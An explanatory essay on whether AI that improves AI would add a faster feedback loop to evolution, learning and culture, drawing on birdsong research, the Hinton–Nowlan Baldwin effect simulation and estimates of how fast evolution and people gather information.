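# Does AI add a faster feedback loop of intelligence to evolution and learning?

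## What are the feedback loops of intelligence, and what is claimed about AI?

Several processes, running at very different speeds, have produced the intelligence on Earth. Natural selection changes the genes of a population over many generations. Development builds a body and a brain from those genes in each individual. Learning changes the brain within one life, and culture passes what one individual learned to others, who may outlive the learner. Since the nineteenth century, philosophers, psychologists and biologists have noticed that some of these processes share a pattern in which variants arise and the more successful ones persist. Many came to describe the processes as nested, with the slower ones setting the conditions in which the faster ones run.

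Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) believe that AI systems that help build better AI systems would form another feedback loop, faster than the biological and cultural ones, and that this loop would raise capability beyond the human level.

### Try, judge, keep

A feedback loop of this kind is a repeated cycle with three steps. Something changes (try), the change meets a test that separates better results from worse (judge), and some of what did well carries over into the next round (keep). The American psychologist Donald Campbell set out much the same requirements in 1960 and repeated them in his last paper, *From Evolutionary Epistemology Via Selection Theory to a Sociology of Scientific Validity* (1997). He listed a source of variation, a consistent selection process, and a way to preserve and copy what selection favoured. The test can happen without anyone judging, as when a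 hard winter kills the smaller birds in a flock.

Retention is what one round passes on to the next, and generation time is how long a round takes. Short rounds help little without retention, and even with it they help little if the test gives no hint of where to look next. Gary Cziko's chapter *Universal Selection Theory*, in *Without Miracles* (1995), gives the example of a thief with a stolen bank card. The thief can try all 10,000 possible PINs, but a wrong number reveals nothing about which numbers are closer, so the thief learns only which PINs fail. A farmer looking for the right amount of fertiliser is better off, because they can learn from each harvest whether more was better.

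When two feedback loops run at different speeds, the faster one is the inner loop, and the slower one, which sets the conditions for it, is the outer loop. *Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning* (Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues, 2022) bases a mathematical theory of life on this separation. In this theory, slow-changing variables, such as genes, absorb information from fast-changing ones and pass information back to them, which helps the organism predict its surroundings. Genes can absorb information indirectly. What an animal learns is not written into its genes, but learning can affect which genes succeed, an influence biologists call the Baldwin effect.

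### One song, four processes

The song of the zebra finch, a small Australian bird, depends on all four processes.

Evolution is the first feedback loop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, natural selection requires variation in a population, inheritance of at least some of that variation, and a struggle for existence in which some variants help their bearers survive and reproduce. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes supply the variants, and DNA retains the ones that spread. Each round of the loop takes one generation, which is months for a zebra finch and 25 to 30 years for a human.

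Evolution gave the finch a vocal organ, brain circuits for song and, apparently, some biases about how a song should sound, but not a complete song. A male raised in acoustic isolation improvises an odd, variable song with long and often repeated syllables. *Atypical birdsong and artificial languages provide insights into how communication systems are shaped by learning, use, and transmission* reviews experiments in which Fehér and colleagues used such males as tutors. Young finches can copy an adult very accurately, but these pupils shifted the odd song back towards the normal one. They copied the number of syllable repetitions when it was within the range of wild song and reduced it when it was not.

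Development builds a bird from its genes, including the song circuits and the timing of the period in which a young male can learn. Mostly it carries out what evolution supplied, with adjustments for circumstances such as food. Parts of it resemble try, judge and keep, because a growing brain forms more connections between nerve cells than it will need and loses many that activity does not sustain. But the connections it keeps are lost when the individual dies, and the next chick starts again from DNA. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* sets out the standard Darwinian view, in which natural selection works between the organism and its environment, and growth inside the body is not itself subject to selection. Whether development is a separate loop is therefore debatable. One can count it as a loop whose results last only one lifetime, or as the step that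 builds evolution's variants so that the environment can test them.

The learning loop is much easier to see. *Correctness is its own reward* (2025) describes how a young male songbird first memorises an adult tutor's song and later practises alone. Nobody rewards or corrects him, so he has to compare his own singing with some stored standard, and his brain has to generate the reward. Dopamine, a chemical messenger, probably carries that reward. During practice, dopamine activity in the song circuit follows how well the bird sings each syllable, according to studies cited in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* (2026), and by about 89 days after hatching the song is close to its fixed adult form. The review *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* (2025) reports that young finches copied their tutors poorly when experimenters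 depleted dopamine in one part of that circuit. Each attempt takes seconds, and the bird's brain stores the improvement, which is lost when the bird dies.

A bird's song dies with it unless another bird has copied it. *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* (2026) shows how few singers a song can depend on. In the zoo population it describes of regent honeyeaters, an Australian species, only two males, both from the wild, still sang the traditional Blue Mountains song. The zoo-bred males had the genes and brains of honeyeaters but lacked the song. In the first year of tutoring, no juvenile learned it. After the team revised its methods, 32 males, or 42% of the zoo males, sang songs that were statistically indistinguishable from it.

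| Process | What varies | What does the judging | What it retains | One round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Genes | Survival and reproduction | DNA | A generation |
| Development (debatable) | Growing cells and connections | Signals and activity in the body | The body and brain, for one life | Hours to years |
| Individual learning | Behaviour | Reward, error, comparison with a memory | Changes in the brain, for one life | Seconds to days |
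| Culture | Songs, words, tools, ideas | Use, and what others choose to copy | Other people's memories, writing, objects | Minutes to a generation |

Humans add cumulative culture, in which knowledge and skill build up over generations because people learn from one another. Birdsong has little of this. The comparison with evolution is weakest here. Languages vary and pass from parent to child, but Campbell pointed out that Portuguese is not adapted to Portugal. Romanian would serve as well, given a dozen or so loan-words for gathering cork. A process can therefore have plenty of variation and retention and still improve nothing, if its test does not favour improvement. The psychologist Henry Plotkin, in *Knowledge and Adapted Biological Structures* (1997), agreed that the analogy becomes weak once culture enters, because people use language to pass on information quickly and by many routes,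 and social pressures affect what they take in. Christophe Heintz objects to Campbell's assumption that blind variation and selective retention drive the growth of science.

### Campbell, Plotkin and Dennett

Campbell described a hierarchy of shortcuts. A creature without eyes finds a wall by bumping into it, while sight or a blind person's cane can detect the wall first. Campbell called these substitutes "vicarious" selectors because they do in advance, and with less loss, some of the weeding out that injury or death would otherwise do. Evolution produced the basic ones by blind trial. By 1974 Campbell had listed ten levels, from bacteria that search without memory to language, cultural transmission and science. He thought the later levels were more efficient than the earlier ones, though not necessarily more accurate, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A selector can also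 vary and be selected by another selector one level up, as Francis Heylighen's summary *Evolutionary Epistemology* for the Principia Cybernetica Web explains, so a loop of this sort can improve its own means of judging.

Plotkin and Odling-Smee (1981) used fewer levels in *A multiple-level model of evolution and its implications for sociobiology*. They argued that selection on genes was the primary process and had given rise to three subsidiary ones: development, individual learning and what they called socioculture. The slow level, selection on genes, matters a great deal in this account. Plotkin later argued that a mind might consider so many things that thinking works quickly only because inherited constraints direct it to the right part of the search. If the genes behind those constraints were scrambled, human thought would become slow and imprecise, if it survived at all.

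The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a tower of four kinds of creature. *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) summarises and partly criticises this account. "Darwinian" creatures adapt only through mutation and selection. "Skinnerian" creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives. "Popperian" creatures test options in their heads and discard bad ones before acting, which Karl Popper described as letting our theories "die in our stead". "Gregorian" creatures use language and other social tools to draw on what many individuals have found out.

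Godfrey-Smith raises two objections that bear on any attempt to add a level to the tower. First, some learning is not trial and error. Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicts food by registering a correlation, and an animal that could not track the consequences of its own actions could in principle do the same. Second, the levels above the Skinnerian one probably don't form a single sequence, since several abilities branch off from there in no fixed order. Social learning, for instance, is more widespread than the ability to test an action in the mind, and did not require that ability to evolve first. The levels are useful for sorting mechanisms, but they give no reason to expect another one.

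### How developers train an AI system

A modern AI model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights so that the model does better on some data or task.

For a language model, the first and largest stage is pretraining. The model receives an enormous amount of text, much of it written by people, and at each point assigns probabilities to what comes next. A formula called the loss measures how badly it predicted. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight at once, which direction of change would reduce the loss, and the computer moves each weight a small step that way. In its simplest form the rule is

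$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L(w_t)$$

where $w_t$ stands for the weights after step $t$, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Repeated over trillions of fragments of text, these steps produce a model that has picked up grammar, facts and a good deal of skill.

This is a feedback loop in the broad sense, but it mostly lacks Campbell's blind variation, because the calculation gives the direction of change. Cziko used backpropagation as a counterexample to the idea that every gain in fit comes from selection. He added that the method can leave a network stuck at a mediocre solution, and that the remedy is to restart from different random weights, which reintroduces blind variation.

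Reinforcement learning, which usually comes after pretraining, is closer to the finch's practice. The model attempts a task, such as writing a program, and a test, a person or another model scores the attempt. Training then makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The score may be a single number, which shows how well the model did but not why. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* (Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues, 2021) points out that evolution has the same bottleneck, because information from the environment reaches it only through fitness.

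A slower, outer loop runs around these inner loops. Developers propose changes to the algorithms, data or design, try them in small experiments, keep those that help, and train a new generation of the model. Each generation typically takes months. The new model may start from the old one's weights or from scratch, but code, data and know-how carry over either way. People have run this outer loop from the start, and AI now does a growing share of the work.

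### The claim about AI

Recursive self-improvement is the name for AI helping to make better AI, which then helps more. The mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and the writer Vernor Vinge in 1993 gave well-known early arguments that it would transform the world. As an addition to the series that runs from evolution to culture, the claim has three parts:

1. AI that improves AI forms a further feedback loop, distinct from those that already exist.
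2. That loop is faster than they are.
3. It yields superhuman capability.

Each part of the claim can be false even if the others are true. AI research is part of science, which was already the top level of Campbell's hierarchy, so AI that speeds up the research might count as a better tool for culture rather than a new loop. The case for a new loop is stronger if AI systems themselves propose the changes, evaluate the results and pass the gains to successors that do all of this better.

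Whether AI's feedback loop is faster depends on what it is compared with. A new generation of AI models takes far less time than a human generation, but far more than a finch's next attempt at a syllable. A short round of feedback may also bring only a small gain.

Capability is superhuman when it exceeds that of the best humans on a stated range of tasks. The range matters because a system can be superhuman at one task and capable of little else, like the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. A fast feedback loop also doesn't necessarily surpass the standard it starts with. A young zebra finch practises at great speed for weeks but ends up singing roughly as his tutor does, because he judges his own song against his tutor's.

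## How do evolution, development and learning affect one another?

A male zebra finch doesn't pass on what he learns through practice in his genes, so his learning can influence evolution only indirectly, through the Baldwin effect. An animal that can learn a useful behaviour survives and breeds, which gives its descendants time to evolve genes that make the behaviour innate or easier to learn. James Mark Baldwin, Conwy Lloyd Morgan and Henry Fairfield Osborn each described this effect in 1896.

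Turney's *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* explains the effect with a short-necked animal that stretches to reach the leaves of a tall tree. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck would have expected its offspring to inherit slightly longer necks because the parent had stretched. Baldwin's version needs only natural selection. The offspring inherit the ability to stretch, which keeps the population fed while, over many generations, chance mutations for longer necks appear and spread.

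### Twenty genes and a thousand guesses

The idea stayed on the fringe of evolutionary biology for decades. Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987) revived it with a simulation so simple that readers can check much of it by hand.

They imagined an organism whose brain has 20 possible connections, each controlled by its own gene. A gene can be 1 (the connection is present), 0 (it is absent) or ? (learning can switch it on or off). Only one of the 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 possible wirings is useful, and by convention it is the one with all 20 connections present. A brain with 19 correct connections does no better than a brain with none, so natural selection cannot favour one organism over another until one gets all 20 right by luck.

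*Evolution, Learning, and Culture* (Belew, 1990) replicates the simulation and gives its settings. The population is 1,000. At the start, each gene has a 50% chance of being ?, a 25% chance of being 1, and a 25% chance of being 0. There is no mutation, so new combinations come only from mixing the genes of two parents. Each organism gets up to 1,000 guesses in its life and stops if it finds the right wiring. Each guess sets all its open switches at random. This learning is very crude because a wrong guess gives no information about what to try next, as with the thief and the PINs.

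An organism's fitness, which determines its chance of becoming a parent, depends on $g$, the number of guesses it needed:

$$F = 1 + \frac{19\,(1000-g)}{1000}$$

An organism born with all 20 connections correct needs no guesses and scores 20. One that succeeds on guess 500 scores 10.5, and one that never succeeds scores 1. An organism with even one 0 among its genes can never succeed.

Now take an organism with ten correct genes and ten open ones. One guess has a chance of 1 in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,024, of being right. The chance that all 1,000 guesses fail is (1 − 1/1,024)<sup>1,000</sup>, which is about 0.38, so the organism finds the answer in about 62% of lives. The same calculation for other numbers of open genes, with all the remaining genes correct, gives:

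| Open genes | Chance of success in 1,000 guesses | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 12 | 22% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 8 | 98% | 15.2 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 0 | no guessing needed | 20 |

Without learning, fitness is 1 everywhere except for a single spike at 20. Learning adds a slope around the spike, because swapping one open gene for a correct one doubles the chance that any given guess succeeds. An organism closer to the full set of correct genes therefore leaves more offspring than one further away. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to searching for a needle in a haystack while someone tells you when you are getting close.

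Only about three of the first 1,000 organisms have no wrong genes, since (3/4)<sup>20</sup> is about 0.003. But an organism that finds the answer early is up to 20 times as likely to become a parent as one that fails, and its genes spread fast. By about generation 20 the wrong genes have disappeared, and the remaining genes are roughly 55% correct and 45% open, according to the summary in *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024). Hinton and Nowlan never got a solution without learning.

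Twenty generations of 1,000 is 20,000 organisms, far fewer than the million or so that a blind search would need. But the number of attempts is no smaller. Nearly every organism in the first generation fails, so that generation alone makes almost a million guesses, about as many as there are wirings. The fast inner loop still has a real advantage, because a guess takes much less time and energy than growing a new animal. That advantage depends on a quick attempt giving the organism much the same information as a slow one.

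The Baldwin effect also depends on the organism being able to tell when it has succeeded. Hinton and Nowlan assume this ability, and note that it would have to exist before the effect could start. The finch can tell by comparing its own song with its memory of the tutor's.

### Did the learned answer become innate?

Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, argue that most people misread the simulation. The 0s vanish, but many open genes remain, so the population has evolved to be good at learning the answer and still has to learn it in every generation. That it evolved to learn well is not very surprising. For Fontanari and Santos, the Baldwin effect means that the learned behaviour becomes innate, which requires the open genes to disappear too.

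This is partly a dispute about what "the Baldwin effect" means. Downing's *Development and the Baldwin Effect* divides the process into two phases. In the first, learning gives an advantage to organisms whose genes are already close to the right answer. In the second, chance genetic changes make the learned behaviour innate. The 1987 simulation clearly showed the first phase but did not complete the second. If the term means only that learning steers genetic evolution, the first phase is enough to count as the Baldwin effect.

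To test for the second phase, Fontanari and Santos ran the simulation at least 100,000 times for each group of settings. They followed each run until the population either consisted of identical, correct organisms or could no longer get there. With Hinton and Nowlan's settings, 16.7% of runs ended with all 20 genes correct in every organism, after about 2,000 generations on average. In one failed run, an open gene had spread to the whole population by generation 91, and without mutation the correct version could not come back.

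Learning raised the chance of success from about one in ten million to one in six. Success without learning was too rare to measure easily, so Fontanari and Santos extrapolated its probability from runs that started with more correct genes. The exact figure deserves some caution, but the gap is around a millionfold. Their paper therefore supports the claim it begins by criticising, with better evidence than the original work had.

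In earlier work, Fontanari and Santos found that even without learning, a perfect organism's genes can spread once it appears if half of the genes in the population are correct to begin with. Hinton and Nowlan had thought that the organism would lose its advantage as soon as it mated, because its offspring would inherit a broken-up combination of its genes.

None of this shows how often such problems occur in nature. Fontanari and Santos think that organs which are useless until complete are unlikely to exist, since complex organs evolved from simpler ones that were already useful for something. Hinton and Nowlan wrote that the Baldwin effect is of little interest if evolution can normally proceed through a series of small improvements, and that it matters only where no such series exists.

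Cooperation can also supply a slope. Houghton replaced learning with cooperation in the simulation. The 1,024 organisms each have 20 genes that are either 1 or 0, and they form random groups of four. A group succeeds if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member has a 1. At each step, successful groups stay together and the others reshuffle. After 20 steps, the members of groups that succeeded early are more likely to breed.

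Houghton started each gene with a 30% chance of being 1, which gives about one successful group among the first 256. The average number of correct genes then rose quickly to 16 and slowly towards 20. It slowed because once members average 16 correct genes, their group succeeds 97% of the time, so a member gains little from another correct gene of its own. When Houghton added a breeding advantage for individuals with all 20 correct, the average rose quickly to 20. Without cooperation, the population never found the answer. Rewarding partial solutions therefore seems essential in both simulations. Learning makes this possible by filling gaps in one organism, and cooperation does so by pooling the genes of several.

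### When learning slows evolution

The bottom of the table above shows how learning can weaken selection for correct genes. An organism with five open genes scores 19.4 on average, against 20 for one born with everything correct. With a single open gene, the average is 19.96. In a population of 1,000, luck can easily outweigh a difference that small. Selection acts on what organisms do, and learning makes these organisms behave almost equally well despite their genetic differences.

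More effective learning hides more of the genetic differences between organisms from selection. Suppose each organism had a million guesses instead of a thousand. One with ten open genes would almost always succeed, usually very early in life, and its fitness would average 19.98. It would gain almost nothing from better genes. Fontanari and Santos found this pattern when they varied the number of guesses. With very few guesses, learning hardly ever works and the right answer rarely becomes innate, but too many guesses also make it less likely to become innate. For 20 genes the best number was around 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, well below the 1,000 Hinton and Nowlan used. Learning even reduced the odds of the right answer becoming innate if correct genes were already common at the start and open genes were rare.

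They then let the number of guesses evolve, starting each organism with a random value between 1 and 2,000. In the runs that ended with an innate answer, selection had favoured high values, because an organism with more guesses left over scores higher under the fitness formula. The number that helps an individual is higher than the number that most helps the population make the answer innate. Learning, the inner loop, can therefore slow evolution, the outer loop, by improving at its own task.

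However, learning also has drawbacks. Turney complains that many researchers looked only at its benefits, and lists several problems: learning uses energy, the animal is vulnerable until it has mastered the behaviour, and it may never get the right experience. An animal that has to find out by trial and error which snakes are dangerous may not survive. These drawbacks favour instinct in a stable environment, but the benefits of learning may outweigh them in a changing one, because genes adapt too slowly to keep up. So learning may speed evolution up early on, when a new behaviour would otherwise need a large genetic leap, and slow it down later by making the remaining genetic improvements less valuable.

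### Evolving a better learner

Evolution also affects learning, because it supplies the brain that learning starts from. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, tested this with small artificial neural networks. Each network inherits its starting weights and then trains briefly on a task by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights described earlier. The program selects parents by their scores after training. Each offspring gets a copy of its parent's weights from before training, with random noise added, so nothing learned is inherited, as in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation.

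On one task, balancing a pole on a moving platform, the combined method appeared to fail. Networks trained only by gradient descent, or evolved in the usual way without learning, kept the pole up for the full 1,000 time steps. After 2,000 generations of the combined method, the network kept it up for about 5 steps, no better than an untrained one. But its choices of left or right agreed with those of the successful networks more often than chance would explain.

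The clearer result came from a task in which the network learns facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. Over 4,000 generations the networks again got no better at the task itself, but they became able to learn it about ten times as fast. When Midler and Vazquez trained them fully, a network with no evolutionary history needed 1,597 passes through the data to reach the target, and a network from the last generation needed 148.

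That speed took a lot of training to evolve. The populations began at 100 networks, and each network trained for 100 passes in every generation, so 4,000 generations may have taken as many as 40 million passes to save a learner about 1,450. That much training is worthwhile only if a great many learners use the result, as they do in a species where every newborn starts from the evolved brain.

The journal eLife published the paper in August 2026 with its reviews, before any revision, and called the evidence incomplete. One reviewer asked how much selection contributed to the results, and wanted a comparison with a network that repeatedly trains a little and receives some noise, without selection. That comparison would not be quite like for like if the network kept its trained weights, because Midler and Vazquez's networks do not pass theirs on. Choosing the parents at random would be a cleaner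 test. The reviewer also thought that a single task was a poor stand-in for evolution, which prepares an animal for many.

The other reviewer doubted that the method was new. Song and colleagues had described a very similar one, called ES-MAML, in 2020, and Hinton and Nowlan's organisms already inherited a starting point without inheriting what their parents had learned. This reviewer also suspected that the results depended heavily on the amount of training per generation, and suggested that evolution may have sped up learning by pushing apart the network's internal representations of the different items, which would make the problem easier for gradient descent. If so, the networks had not learned anything about plants and animals in advance. The finding that evolved starting points can speed up learning fits with earlier work, but the paper does not yet establish why it happened here.

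### Development shapes what selection can choose from

Both simulations skip development. Hinton and Nowlan gave each connection its own gene, and Midler and Vazquez let offspring inherit every weight in the network. Real genes build a brain through development, and a genome is far too small to specify each of the brain's connections.

This makes the second phase of the Baldwin effect harder, because a useful change in a brain may have no corresponding change in a gene. Downing gives the example of a chess player, who learns openings that no gene could specify. At most, a few genes might alter the chemistry of a brain region and give a child a better memory for sequences in general. The indirect link between genes and behaviour also rules out writing what an animal has learned straight into its DNA, because something would have to work backwards from the finished behaviour, through learning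 and growth, to the genes that would have produced it.

Downing added a simple form of development to the 1987 simulation. The target is a string of 20 or 40 zeros and ones. The genome contains a piece of string, which serves as a blueprint, and rules for extending or altering it, which serve as a recipe. Evolution sets the balance between them. A repetitive target such as 010101 suits a recipe because a short rule can produce the whole string, while the shortest description of a random target is often the string itself. Development helped the Baldwin effect in some cases and hindered it in others, and in some the population made no progress without development. The most interesting result was that blueprints and recipes evolved to work together on large targets, with learning filling in the rest.

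Development also affects evolution when no learning is involved. Even if mutations are random, the bodies they produce are not a random sample of possible bodies. If the same genes control the growth of the left and right legs, a mutation will tend to lengthen both, so selection will seldom have an animal with one long leg to act on. Biologists call this developmental bias. It can speed up evolution when traits that need to change together do so, and slow it down when development rarely produces the variant that would help.

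The bias itself evolves, because selection also changes how genes regulate one another. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) explores whether evolution could in principle get better at evolving, since it alters the process that generates the variation it acts on. The usual view is that selection favours only what works now, so it cannot prepare a species for environments it has never encountered, and any change in development is as likely to hamper future evolution as to help it.

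Watson and colleagues think learning theory can explain how evolution could prepare organisms for new conditions without foresight. A neural network learns by adjusting the connections between simple units, and selection can adjust the regulatory links between genes in a comparable way. A network trained on past examples can often deal with new ones if they share a structure with the old. Development might do the same. If past environments have repeatedly favoured long front legs together with long back legs, the genes may come to link the two, and a mutation could then produce a well-proportioned animal of a size that has never existed before. The link would help only if new environments also favoured front and back legs that match, and would be a handicap if they didn't.

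### Is evolution a kind of learning?

In at least one case the answer is yes, as a matter of algebra. Suppose that a large population contains several variants, that variant $i$ makes up a share $x_i$ of it, and that each of its members leaves $w_i$ offspring on average. In the next generation its share is

$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\,w_i}{\sum_j x_j\,w_j}$$

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, has the same form. The probability of hypothesis $h_i$ after an observation $d$ is

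$$P(h_i \mid d) = \frac{P(h_i)\,P(d \mid h_i)}{\sum_j P(h_j)\,P(d \mid h_j)}$$

If two variants each make up half of a population and one leaves three times as many offspring as the other, their shares of the next generation will be 75% and 25%. Similarly, if two hypotheses are equally likely and one makes an observation three times as probable as the other does, their probabilities after that observation will be 75% and 25%. A variant's share of the population corresponds to a hypothesis's probability, and its fitness corresponds to how well the hypothesis predicted the observation.

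The match is exact but narrow. The first equation leaves out mutation, the mixing of genes between parents, and luck, which matters in small populations. In both equations, a variant or hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero, so the parallel covers judging and keeping variants or hypotheses but does not cover how new ones are tried.

Watson and colleagues make the broader and less firm claim that the processes that change gene networks and neural networks are "functionally equivalent". Researchers can test this in a model by comparing how the two kinds of network change, but they would need evidence about real lineages to show that one has learned from its past in this way.

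Vanchurin and colleagues go furthest, trying to turn what they call an obvious analogy between learning and selection into a full mathematical correspondence. In their theory, fitness corresponds to a loss function, the same sort of quantity that AI training reduces, and evolution consists of reducing it. They hold that life needs variables that change on at least three well-separated timescales, with the environment changing fastest, the organism's body and behaviour more slowly, and its genes slowest. The slow variables need only a statistical summary of the fast ones, so genes can adapt a bird to the usual winter without tracking each day's weather. If the environment's basic properties change faster than the organism and its lineage can learn them, the lineage dies out.

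This usefully describes how the nested loops fit together and explains why a slow loop can control a fast one without tracking each of its changes. It is weaker as proof that evolution is learning, because much of that conclusion is already in the premises. Vanchurin and colleagues assume that every evolving system has a loss function that falls over time, and that surviving amounts to solving an optimisation problem. But in nature an organism's fitness often depends on what other organisms do. Predators and prey can keep adapting to each other for a very long time without either becoming better at surviving.

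## How fast does each loop gather information?

If evolution and learning both take in information about the world, we can measure how much each takes in and how quickly. The usual unit is the bit, the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Finding the one useful wiring among Hinton and Nowlan's roughly one million possibilities takes 20 bits, one for each connection. Some AI forecasters count computation instead, which gives very different results for the same loops.

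### Bits per generation

Natural selection gains information only because some variants leave more offspring than others, so the number of offspring limits the gain. If 2 of every 16 young survive, selection keeps one in eight, which is worth three bits to the species as a whole, not to each couple. A page on the forum LessWrong uses this example to explain a limit that R. P. Worden published in 1995, but doubts that the limit is right. Worden's estimate was lower, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation.

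The geneticist Motoo Kimura reached a similar figure in 1961 in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*. Suppose a better version of a gene starts in one of every 1,000 individuals and spreads to all of them. The chance that an individual carries it rises from 1 in 1,000 to certainty, a gain of log<sub>2</sub> 1,000, or about 10 bits. During the spread, carriers of the old version leave fewer offspring, and this loss adds up to the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9. The ratio is 1.44 bits per unit of loss, whatever the starting frequency. Kimura put the loss at 0.199 per generation, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. With about one generation a year, that makes roughly 10<sup>8</sup> bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began.

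The physicist David MacKay found a much higher limit for species that reproduce sexually. His textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003) models a genome of $G$ genes, each either right or wrong, and sets fitness equal to the number of right ones. Each generation produces twice as many offspring as can survive, and the fitter half live.

Without recombination, each offspring is a copy of one parent with a few mutations. Once most genes are right, most mutations do damage. A high mutation rate therefore does more damage than selection can remove, while a low one produces little variation for selection to act on. At the best mutation rate, the population gains about one right gene per generation, however long the genome is. Two good mutations that arise in different families also have to compete, since no descendant can inherit both.

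Recombination mixes the genes of two parents, and this produces far more variation without making the average offspring worse. Take two unrelated parents with 10,000 genes each, half of them right. They differ at about 5,000 genes, and at each of these the offspring gets the right version or the wrong one at random, as if by tossing a coin. The number of right genes among the offspring therefore averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of √5,000 ÷ 2, or about 35. If the better half survive, the average rises by 0.8 standard deviations, which is 28 genes. With a genome 100 times as long, the standard deviation would be ten times as large, and so would the gain. This is where the square root comes from. MacKay's full formula also allows for differences between couples:

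$$\Delta F \approx 0.62\sqrt{G\,f(1-f)}$$

Here $F$ is the average number of right genes and $f$ is the share of genes that are right. For 10,000 genes, half of them right, the formula gives an increase of 31 right genes per generation.

MacKay counts each additional right gene as one bit, but there are other reasonable ways to count. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, define information as how much selection narrows down what would otherwise have evolved by chance. In the example, keeping the better half of the offspring rules out half of the possible genomes, so it provides only one bit of information about any one survivor's genome, even though that survivor has 28 more right genes on average. If selection continues until all 10,000 genes are right, MacKay's count comes to 5,000 bits, because half of the genes were right at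 the start. The other definition gives 10,000 bits, because chance alone would leave each gene as likely to be wrong as right. By MacKay's formula, this takes about 250 generations, so the average gain per generation is 20 bits by the first count and 40 by the second.

The model's weak point is its assumption that every right gene helps by the same amount, regardless of the others. In Hinton and Nowlan's problem, having 19 of the 20 connections right is worth no more than having none right, so without learning, selection can't favor partial solutions for recombination to combine. Recombination can also break up combinations of genes that work well together.

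Hledík and colleagues prove a more general limit, which does not need this assumption:

$$\Delta D \le k\,N\,\langle C\rangle$$

The gain in information, $\Delta D$, can be no larger than $kN\langle C\rangle$. Here $N$ is the population size, $\langle C\rangle$ is the average cost of selection, which measures how unequal the chances of reproducing are, and $k$ is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. This limit is up to $N$ times higher than the early limits because Kimura and Worden left chance out of their models. In a finite population, many mutations spread or disappear by chance, and a slight advantage is enough to shift the odds. Forcing one version of a gene to take over in a single generation requires far more selection per bit, because only its carriers can breed.

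With an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation, or 6 × 10<sup>8</sup> bits in a million generations, a tenth of the human genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues think humans are unlikely to have evolved this way, since some selection was probably strong and some gains were probably reversed. Kimura's rate would give 290,000 bits over the same million generations, so the theoretical limits on evolution differ by a factor of about 2,000. Even the higher limit, 600 bits per human generation, is less than a millionth of a bit per second.

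### A genome is smaller than a brain

The human genome has about three billion bases, the letters of DNA. Each is one of four types, so the genome holds at most 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits, or less than a gigabyte. A human brain has around 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Identifying which of 10<sup>11</sup> cells a synapse connects to takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, around 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this mismatch a "genomic bottleneck" in *A critique of pure learning* (2019).

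The genes must therefore contain compact rules for wiring a brain. The retina, for example, has many millions of nerve cells but only about 100 types (Zheng and Meister, 2024, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*). Cells of one type repeat across the whole field of view, so a change in a single gene can alter thousands of connections in the same way. Zador thinks the bottleneck helps animals because rules that fit through it have to capture general patterns. He also thinks much of what animals do well comes from these inherited rules rather than from clever learning.

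Geoffrey Hinton argued in an online question session in 2014 that learning must supply what the genes leave out. A person has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses and lives for about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so he reasoned that setting the synapses would take some 100,000 pieces of information per second, and that only the senses could provide that many.

Zheng and Meister argue that not all this capacity has to be filled. They allow five bits for the strength of each synapse, which makes 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, or about 50 terabytes. They calculate that someone who learned 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would take in about 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. Genes and learning together would come to about 5 gigabytes, a ten-thousandth of the synapses' capacity. On these figures, a lifetime of learning contributes at most about five times as much as the genome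 could, but both figures are generous upper limits, so the real ratio could be quite different.

### Do people really live at ten bits per second?

Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second comes from measuring what people do. A very good typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when typing random characters, which each carry more information. Most people type more slowly than 120 words a minute. Zimmer (2024) reported in the New York Times that a Finnish team analysed 136 million keystrokes and found an average of 51 words a minute. By the same arithmetic, that is about 4 bits per second.

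People seem to process information slowly even when finger speed is not the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, the competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, and a record holder memorised one in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Memorising a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds is a rate of 17.7 bits per second. The other activities that Zheng and Meister list range from about 5 bits per second, for memorising binary digits, to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The senses take in about 10<sup>9</sup> bits per second, and the gap between that and the rates above remains largely unexplained.

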